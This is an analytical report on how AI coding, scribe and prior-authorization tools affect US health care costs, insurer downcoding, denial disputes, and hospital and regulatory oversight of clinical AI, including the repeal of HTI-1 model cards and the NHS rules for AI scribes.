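In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimated that more intensive coding of hospital stays had cost its member insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that $653 million of this came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% in under three years. The association also found more diagnoses of anaemia but no more blood transfusions. Its members cover over 100 million people, so the total comes to less than $5 per person per year.

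The estimate measures the cost of higher coding, and nobody knows how much of that cost AI caused. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes Luke Chalker, who leads data science at the association, as saying that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity". The association didn't show that any particular diagnosis was wrong. Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026) reports that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-assisted upcoding was more likely.

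The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association had published a larger, nationwide estimate in March. Its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* attributes about $2.3 billion to coding that "may be tied to" AI, including at least $1.67 billion outside hospital stays.

The detailed study from March is more informative about how coding changed. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% between spring 2022 and early 2025. In the other hospitals, it rose from 51.2% to 55.4%. The study's case that AI was responsible rests on timing, surveys of hospitals, and press releases from hospitals and vendors announcing their tools. It doesn't compare hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't.

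The study also examined anaemia after childbirth. In hospitals where this diagnosis increased by more than 30%, it rose from 4.0% of maternity stays to 12.3%, while transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the diagnosis rose from 7.9% to 8.2%. The first group started at about half the others' rate, so its doctors had probably been leaving out real cases. Complete coding could explain a rise to about 8%, but the rise beyond that is harder to explain. Transfusions are only a rough check, though, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron.

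One insurer read patients' charts at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays. Fewer than 20% of the cases it audited met the clinical criteria. This is the strongest evidence of incorrect coding, but the insurer had chosen an extreme case and used its own obstetrician to judge the charts. The audit doesn't show whether software had suggested the diagnoses.

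Insurers expect AI to keep raising their costs. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, nearly 70% of health plans named providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends driving up commercial costs in 2027 (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). PwC forecasts that medical costs for employers' plans will rise by 9% in 2027, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable*. The survey shows what insurers believe, and they have a motive to blame hospitals when premiums rise.

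### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise in coding to an ageing population, more chronic disease and changes in coding rules. It adds that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, leaving hospitals with the sicker patients.

These explanations are reasonable for a gradual national increase, but they fit less well with a sudden jump at a tenth of hospitals, or with anaemia after childbirth, since few births have moved to outpatient clinics. The association also cites a 5% rise in hospitals' case mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence of sicker patients. But hospitals' own codes largely determine that index, so fuller coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

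Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The evidence on earlier EHRs gives this some support. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are real and had been missed before. Others are real but raise the payment without changing the patient's care.

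A wrong diagnosis can also harm the patient if it stays in her record. The next doctor may order tests for it or avoid a drug because of it.

No study has yet separated the effect of AI on coding from the effects of sicker patients, new rules and ordinary billing departments. Nor has any study measured what share of the extra codes is correct in a representative group of hospitals. A convincing study would assign the tools at random and have independent clinicians compare the codes with the charts and any recordings.

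### Would fixed budgets make a difference?

None of these studies compares coding under fee-for-service with coding under a fixed budget. The UCSF team adjusted for each patient's insurer but didn't publish separate results for different kinds of payment. Trilliant combined all payers.

Dai and colleagues compare fee-for-service with Medicare Advantage, but only in theory. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover Medicare patients for a fixed sum per member, and the government pays more for members with more serious recorded illnesses. A fuller note can therefore raise the insurer's income even if the price of the visit stays the same. The doctor's employer gains only if its contract with the insurer entitles it to a share of the extra money.

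A fixed payment per patient still creates an incentive to record more diagnoses if the payment depends on them. Kaiser, which has less reason than most health systems to want extra visits, agreed to pay $556 million to resolve federal allegations of fraudulent Medicare Advantage coding, according to Trilliant. The American Hospital Association cites a MedPAC estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans in 2025. Insurers that complain about hospitals' coding may therefore also profit from their own coding.

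A better comparison would use a clinic whose budget doesn't depend on its codes. If a scribe added as many diagnoses there as in a fee-for-service clinic, more complete notes would more likely explain the increase. If it added far fewer, payment would probably be influencing how clinicians and vendors use the software.

### Insurers cut the codes automatically

Some insurers have responded by downcoding, or replacing a submitted billing code with one that pays less. Dai and colleagues report that Cigna now automatically lowers many level 4 and 5 office visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. Aetna's Medicaid plan in Kentucky has a similar policy. Other insurers compare a doctor's billing levels with those of peers who have similar patients.

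The American Hospital Association objects that automatic downcoding often happens without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers often reverse the cut on appeal. But appeals take staff time. The Peterson institute estimates that a prior authorization request, which takes comparable paperwork, costs a doctor's office $20 to $30. If an appeal costs about the same, a practice would spend at least half of the $40 it was trying to recover, so many practices will presumably accept the cut even when their original code was right.

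Several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn downcoding policies after objections from doctors and scrutiny by state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. Nobody yet knows how much these policies have saved, or how often they have lowered codes that were correct.

### Practices without AI

Insurers may recover the money from practices that never earned it. Suppose the practice in the earlier example billed half its visits at the low level and half at the moderate level before it bought the scribe, bringing in about $1,154,000 a year. The scribe then adds $20,210. If half of all such practices buy a scribe and gain the same amount, an insurer paying those rates could recover the whole increase by cutting every payment by about 0.9%. Each practice with a scribe would keep about $10,000 of its gain, and each practice without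 one would lose about $10,000.

Downcoding aimed at unusually high billing would treat them better. But a rule that requires clear documentation could penalize a doctor who writes short notes, even if the patient's problems justified the code. It would also give that doctor a reason to buy a scribe, so the insurer's attempt to save money could lead to longer notes and wider use of the technology the insurer is complaining about.

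The Peterson institute thinks the practices without AI are more often small, rural or independent. It bases this on federal data about predictive AI in hospitals, which are only a rough guide to who has scribes. Dai and colleagues warn that late adopters could miss the early gains and then face the lower payment rates that insurers set in response to them.

### AI on both sides of prior authorization

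Prior authorization is a payer's requirement that it approve a treatment before paying for it. It may reduce medical and drug spending by up to 5%, according to research the Peterson institute cites. It also creates a lot of paperwork, partly because insurers' rules differ. Four large insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes.

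An insurer may reject a doctor's request for a scan because a document is missing. Each submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the doctor's office $20 to $30. AI can now fill in the form, write the justification and draft an appeal for the doctor, while the insurer's AI sorts requests and helps reviewers decide. Each step becomes easier, but it also becomes cheaper to send another request or ask another question. Workshop participants described "bot wars", in which automated messages go back and forth. The institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the average cost per claim once the price of the software was included.

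Insurers and hospitals both expect AI to save them money. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, projects AI savings of nearly $1 billion in 2026, and that the hospital company HCA expects about $400 million. These savings could lower the cost of care, but some may come from winning billing disputes, which the other side then spends more to fight.

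A more promising approach is to settle the request during the visit. The insurer Highmark and the scribe company Abridge are developing a system to do this. If a doctor asked for 18 physical therapy sessions and the insurer's guideline supported 12, such a system could approve 12 at once and list what the doctor needs to document for the rest. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic, Optum Rx, which UnitedHealth owns, reported 68% fewer denials for missing information and 88% fewer appeals over prescriptions. These are the company's own figures. Settling requests during the visit could spare patients a wait, but it would also bring the insurer's rules into the consultation, through software that the patient may think is only taking notes.

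Medicare itself is testing AI in prior authorization. Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval in advance, but under its WISeR model it now does for a limited set of services that CMS considers prone to waste.

### Disputes over denials

Insurers initially deny about one in ten prior authorization requests. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal only 12% of denials, but they win 82% of those appeals. This suggests that some patients who didn't appeal would have won, but 82% of all denials aren't necessarily wrong, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case.

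AI could lead to more wrongful denials if insurers rely on it too much. Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth and Cigna over denials by algorithm. In the UnitedHealth case, filed in 2023, the plaintiffs allege that the company stopped paying for elderly patients' stays in nursing facilities too soon, based on predictions of how long they would need care. In the Cigna case, the plaintiffs allege that the company's doctors rejected claims in batches without properly reviewing them. Both companies dispute the allegations.

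Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial at the Blue Cross Blue Shield companies. This is a useful safeguard if the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree with the software. A reviewer who approves hundreds of the software's recommendations a day may stop checking them, just as a doctor may stop reading a scribe's drafts.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed doctor or other qualified clinician to make decisions about medical necessity, and bars insurers from letting AI deny care on those grounds. Federal rules deal more with speed and paperwork. Under a rule CMS finalised in 2024, many government-funded and marketplace plans must answer urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven days. By January 2027, they must also let doctors' software look up the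 requirements and receive decisions electronically. None of these rules makes insurers agree on when a treatment is necessary, and that disagreement causes the hardest disputes.

### Proposed remedies

Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, expects AI to "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term but save money later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). Participants in the Peterson workshop were less willing to wait for savings and generally supported changing the price of services. One insurer said that "the cost will explode unless we bring prices down."

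The institute suggests reducing payments for level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding rises suddenly, and for hospital DRGs where coding has become more intense. In the longer term, payers could recalculate the value of each service to reflect how AI has changed the work. Medicare already resets DRG weights every year, so this wouldn't require a new kind of payment system.

Targeting sudden increases would protect practices that haven't changed their coding. But it would penalise a practice that had billed too little for years and had just started to code correctly. A general price cut would avoid that problem, but practices without AI would pay for other practices' gains, as in the example above.

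Disclosure might help payers tell these cases apart. The Peterson institute proposes requiring hospitals and doctors to report when AI has generated or supported a code. Researchers could then compare similar claims with and without AI, which they currently can't do on a large scale. But disclosure wouldn't show whether a code was right, and insurers could misuse it by automatically downcoding every claim that reported AI use.

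Dai and colleagues recommend that health systems disable automatic acceptance of drafts, require clinicians to review every diagnosis and billing element, and audit random notes against the audio. They also want regulators to make insurers' downcoding criteria public and open to appeal. They suggest that hospitals buying scribes include a contract term that refunds part of the fee if insurers later take back the extra revenue. That would give the vendor a reason to care whether the codes hold up under review, but a hospital might do better to judge the scribe on the quality of its notes without considering the extra revenue.

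## Rules and purchasing practices for clinical AI

American hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to test an AI tool and whom to consult before buying it. Since January 2025, a federal rule has made vendors disclose how some of these tools work, but the government will withdraw that requirement on 28 December 2026. After that, clinicians and patients will depend more on each hospital's committees and contracts.

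### What hospitals use predictive AI for

The most detailed figures come from a yearly American Hospital Association survey, which the federal government helps to fund. The survey covers predictive AI, meaning models that sort patients into groups or give them a risk score, as Epic's sepsis model does. AI scribes do a different job, so these figures don't show how hospitals choose or test them.

ONC reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Hospitals in a larger health system were far likelier to use it than independent ones (86% against 37%). Customers of the leading EHR vendor were also ahead, at 90%, against 50% for customers of all the other vendors. The hospitals that used any predictive AI used it for these purposes:

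| Use | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 92% | About the same |
| Finding high-risk outpatients | 78% | 87% |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% |
| Simplifying or automating billing | 36% | 61% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% |
| Monitoring health | 34% | 33% |

Billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive AI. The share of all hospitals, including those without predictive AI, that used it for billing rose from roughly 24% to 43% in a single year. We would expect this if purchasers choose tools that make them money, but it is weaker evidence of that than it seems. Nearly every hospital with predictive AI was already using it to predict inpatients' risks, so that use had little room to grow. A billing tool may also save the billing office work without raising anyone's bill.

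In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their electronic health record (EHR) vendor, 52% used models from other companies and 50% had built some themselves. However, hospitals that used no AI from their EHR vendor were more likely to use AI for billing. The share doing so rose by 60 percentage points to 73%, compared with 58% among hospitals that used the vendor's AI.

ONC thinks this may reflect healthy competition, in which hospitals aren't tied to their EHR vendor's products. It also warns that part of the jump came from whole health systems adopting a tool at once. If a system with 20 hospitals switches on one billing tool, the survey can record 20 new users from one purchasing decision.

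### How many hospitals test their models

In the survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 said they had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% said they had done so for bias, meaning that a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others. Another question found that 79% had checked models after switching them on. Fewer hospitals had tested most or all of their models, with 71% doing so for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% the year before.

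According to MedTech Dive, Paige Nong and colleagues found from the 2023 survey that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them, and they think more hospitals should test models on their own data. ONC's figure for the same year is 80%, but it includes hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The two analyses agree fairly closely on how many hospitals had tested most of their models.

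Many of the hospitals that didn't report testing didn't know whether it had been done. For bias, 21% answered that they didn't know, and for accuracy, 15% did. The survey goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model for bias, any result probably isn't affecting how the hospital uses it.

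The hospitals were describing their own conduct, and only about half of those invited replied. Their answers also don't show how good the tests were. A hospital that ran a model silently for five months, as Mass General Brigham did with the new sepsis model, could give the same answer as one that compared a few weeks of scores with patients' outcomes. Even the hospitals' own trade body, the American Hospital Association, cites the variation in how thoroughly hospitals test models as a reason for clearer governance (*4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap*, 2025).

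The meaning of "accurate" also depends on the model. A sepsis model is accurate if the patients it flags go on to develop sepsis. For a billing model, the hospital may check whether it correctly predicts which claims an insurer will pay. The survey would count careful tests of both equally, although only the sepsis test concerns patients' health.

Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test clinical AI for accuracy and bias. They have fewer statisticians, and a small hospital may see too few cases of a rare illness for a useful test. These hospitals most need someone else to test the tools and publish the results.

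### Who sits on the committee

In 2024, the survey asked for the first time who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Hospitals could give several answers:

| Accountable for evaluation | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Division or department leaders | 60% |
| The clinical decision support committee | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
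| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Clinicians probably sit on many of these committees, because department leaders and decision support committees usually include some. That is an improvement on the way many hospitals bought their EHRs. But the people accountable for evaluating a tool may not be able to refuse it. VA's safety staff, for example, had warned about the unknown queue but couldn't stop further launches.

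The list doesn't include patients. Some committees may have a patient member, but the published answers don't show how many do or whether those members can vote.

A patient member could ask what happens if somebody refuses to let a scribe record the visit, how long the vendor keeps the audio, and whom to contact about a mistake in the note, even if she might not have much to say about a model's AUROC. A committee made up entirely of hospital employees could easily overlook these questions. But one patient among a dozen staff may still have little influence, so the seat alone is probably not enough to protect patients. Patients got the right to read their notes through a trial and a federal law, neither of which depended on a seat on a hospital committee.

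### What vendors have had to disclose

In December 2023, ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which extended certification to the predictive models built into record systems. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) describes the requirements as a response to the spread of automated decision tools trained on health records. Certification is voluntary, but the rule still reaches nearly every hospital. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software.

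Under HTI-1, a vendor that includes a predictive tool in its certified software must give users 31 pieces of information about it, called source attributes. People in the industry call the result a "model card" and often compare it to the nutrition label on food. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, the attributes cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
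- what it is for, and which patients it is meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

The vendor must also say whether the tool uses certain patient data, such as demographics or social circumstances. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to get a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. Certified decision support already had to come with some of this information, including its developer and funding source. If the funding entry for Practice Fusion's pain alert was honest, a doctor who looked it up would have found a drug company and had good reason to distrust the alert.

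A model card could have helped a hospital decide whether to switch on the first version of Epic's sepsis model. A member of the AI committee could have read in the description of the training data that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, and asked how the model performed against a clinical definition. But the vendor writes the card, and Epic could have listed the same flattering AUROC that it gave its customers. Such a figure can be honestly calculated and still mislead, and it would have reassured a committee that read only the performance line.

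The rule puts the duty on the vendor. A hospital does not have to read the card, test the tool or show the card to patients. When ONC finalised HTI-1, Healthcare Dive reported that the information was for "a limited set of identified users". The rule also generally doesn't cover tools that a hospital buys from another company and that aren't part of the certified record system.

### The decision to remove the model cards

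In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement, and it took comments until 27 February 2026. The final version came out in October as part of the HTI-5 rule. It removes all 31 attributes for predictive tools, along with vendors' duty to manage the tools' risks. Pennic adds that the certification programme will no longer check whether vendors monitor a model for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change.

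ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that other authorities were responsible for the safety of algorithms. According to the law firm Reed Smith's description of the proposal, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In the final rule, ONC argues that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and so give hospitals more choice.

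According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and oversee their safety, and that few of them would read a card at a bedside. This answers ONC's main argument well. Before nurses use a new infusion pump, someone should have checked how the hospital tested it, even though the nurses don't check this themselves.

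Both sides have little evidence, though. ONC's observation was about clinicians, so it is weak evidence about purchasing committees. The commenters did discuss committees, but they didn't establish how often those committees used a card to reject or change a tool. The requirement will end after just under two years, which is a short time for a hospital that reviews its contracts every few years. ONC could have surveyed the committees before deciding.

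ONC is only partly right that other authorities are handling the matter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, but many decision support tools inside record systems don't. For those, Nonalgorithmic says, the only federal protection left is a rule against discrimination in health care. It requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools discriminate, and to reduce the risk. Hospitals must still do this even though vendors no longer have to supply the information that would help them find bias.

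The expected savings go mainly to vendors. Pennic puts them at $108.1 million a year, and the headline figure of $1.55 billion is the present value of saving that amount every year forever. The estimate covers the whole rule, so the model cards account for only part of the savings. Vendors could pass some of the savings on to hospitals, and hospitals could spend that money on their own tests, but neither is required to.

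What the health sector wanted from HHS, ONC's parent department, was rather different from the final rule. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that in June 2026, four months before ONC issued the rule, respondents wanted help with governing AI and evaluating AI tools.

HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the disclosure requirement is still formally in force in early December. In *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter dated 16 November, GAO checked whether the health department had followed the required steps for a major rule. It didn't investigate whether hospitals would be worse off without the cards. The summary could be mistaken for an endorsement because it says GAO found that the rule reduces burden and supports innovation, but the letter itself attributes that view to the department.

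### Asking for the same information in a contract

A hospital can still demand everything on a model card before it signs a purchase agreement. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the card's 31 attributes into the agreement and requiring them again with every model update. It also advises hospitals to monitor their tools themselves and record which alerts staff overrode, which outputs they reversed and how long each review took.

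This advice is sensible for a large health system with lawyers and data scientists. An independent rural hospital can ask for the same terms, but the vendor loses little by refusing.

For AI scribes, access to evidence matters as much as disclosure, because some tools keep no recordings. A contract could require the vendor to keep audio from a small random sample of visits, with the patients' agreement, until someone has compared it with the notes.

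GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) mentions a developer whose coding software reached more than 95% accuracy at a health system with five hospitals and saved its emergency departments over $1 million a year in coding costs. A buyer would want to know who judged the accuracy and whether the wrong codes were mostly too high or too low. On 100,000 visits, an error rate just under 5% could mean nearly 5,000 wrong codes. If the errors were evenly split, their effects on the hospital's revenue would largely cancel out, but individual patients would still be affected. If most were too high, they would raise revenue and make the software look better to the finance department than it should.

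A hospital's ability to drop a tool also matters. It can drop an AI scribe much more easily than an EHR, because the finished notes stay in its own record system. It can lose that advantage by signing a five-year contract or by choosing a tool that its EHR vendor bundles with other products. A short contract, with a fixed date for asking clinicians whether they want to keep the tool, would preserve some of their influence at little cost. However, VA's experience with Oracle suggests that one-year terms do little for a buyer with no practical alternative.

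### Voluntary guidance in the United States

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. They ask hospitals to set up a formal structure for overseeing AI, find out how vendors tested their tools, check the tools for bias, and keep monitoring them after launch. Hospitals are also asked to train their staff and to tell patients when AI directly affects their care.

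The guidance goes further on representation than the federal survey does. It recommends that oversight take account of the people AI affects, including staff and patients. A hospital could follow that advice either by giving patients two votes on its committee or by inviting a patient adviser to one meeting a year.

Results would mostly stay private. The guidance encourages hospitals to report AI safety problems confidentially, for instance through patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals and look for patterns. Confidentiality makes hospitals more willing to report embarrassing failures, but it also prevents patients, and other hospitals considering the same tool, from looking those failures up.

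The guidance was voluntary when the two organisations published it, so hospitals faced no penalty for ignoring it. That could change if the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals take very seriously. Until then, it is best seen as a set of good recommendations. Hospitals that adopt it may well run their AI better, but the effect will be hard to measure because hospitals that volunteer for extra oversight were probably more careful to begin with.

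### NHS England's rules for scribes

In England, a hospital or family practice must do more before it starts using an AI scribe. NHS England, the national body for the health service, issued guidance on scribes in April 2025 that draws on existing safety standards and data protection law. The buyer needs a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in managing risk. The officer oversees a written record of what could go wrong, such as the scribe leaving an allergy out of the note, and what the organisation will do about it. The buyer must also assess the risks to patients' privacy.

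The supplier has to produce its own safety case, and AI scribes that summarise a consultation generally have to be registered as medical devices. Staff should tell patients about the scribe, and the clinician remains responsible for checking the note.

Unlike the American rules, these give a named clinician a formal part in the decision. A conscientious safety officer can insist on a fix before launch and point to a legal standard when a manager is in a hurry. Patients are entitled to information about the scribe but not to a say in the purchase. The buyer mainly has to document safety and privacy. The rules leave trials to determine whether clinicians finish work earlier or patients get more attention.

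In June 2025, weeks after the guidance was published, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote to NHS organisations to warn that scribes that didn't meet the requirements were in wide use. Clinicians could sign up for a scribe on their own phones, and many evidently liked it enough to use it without completing the required paperwork. The usual problem with EHRs is that clinicians don't choose them, but here clinicians chose the software themselves and put patients' privacy at risk.

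The letter shows that NHS England was monitoring the use of unapproved scribes, and that a buyer's duties have little effect if clinicians can bypass the buyer. It doesn't show how many patients those scribes harmed, if any, or whether approved ones make fewer mistakes.

### A smaller first step at VA

VA bought its AI scribes more cautiously than its EHR. This time it held a competition and chose two companies, Abridge and Knowtex. It planned to try their products at about ten medical centres in 2025 before wider use in 2026.

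A trial of two AI scribes lets VA's clinicians compare them, and VA can drop the worse one without moving anyone's records. VA also has little reason to want longer notes for billing, so a scribe would have to succeed there mainly by saving time or improving care.

A trial protects users only if a bad result can stop the purchase. VA kept installing its new EHR without fully following GAO's advice on user satisfaction. It could easily repeat this mistake with AI scribes, which clinicians tend to praise even when the audit log shows no time saved. VA could avoid this by publishing, before the wider rollout, how accurate the notes must be and how many clinicians must want to keep the tool.

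### Checks that have changed decisions

The best evidence comes from arrangements where someone compares an AI tool's output with an independent judgement and has the power to act on the difference. Medicare's recovery auditors did this for hospital codes, as did Mass General Brigham for the sepsis model. The VA's rule against launching with serious faults is a similar check.

A newer example is Medicare's WISeR pilot, which uses AI in prior authorization in six states. Medicare, the buyer, pays the technology companies partly out of what they save by refusing treatment, so they have an obvious reason to refuse too much. In October 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, released government records it had obtained through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the pilot's first three months, CMS demanded that four of the six companies correct problems, including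 late decisions, denials that looked inaccurate and an online portal that wasn't ready at launch.

The records also show how much human review mattered in Texas. Of every 100 requests, the AI approved 62. Clinicians reviewed the other 38 and approved 22 of them, bringing the total approved to 84.

A patient whose request the AI didn't approve had a better than even chance of approval once a person reviewed it. Without that review, the 22 patients whose requests were later approved would have been refused or would have had to appeal. The software wasn't necessarily wrong in those 22 cases. If its job was to approve the easy requests and leave the doubtful ones to a clinician, many later approvals would be expected.

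CMS had measured the right things and used its power as a buyer to complain, though the figures don't show whether the companies then improved. It hadn't told the public about its demands. Patients and doctors in the six states learned of them only because an outside group sued for the records.
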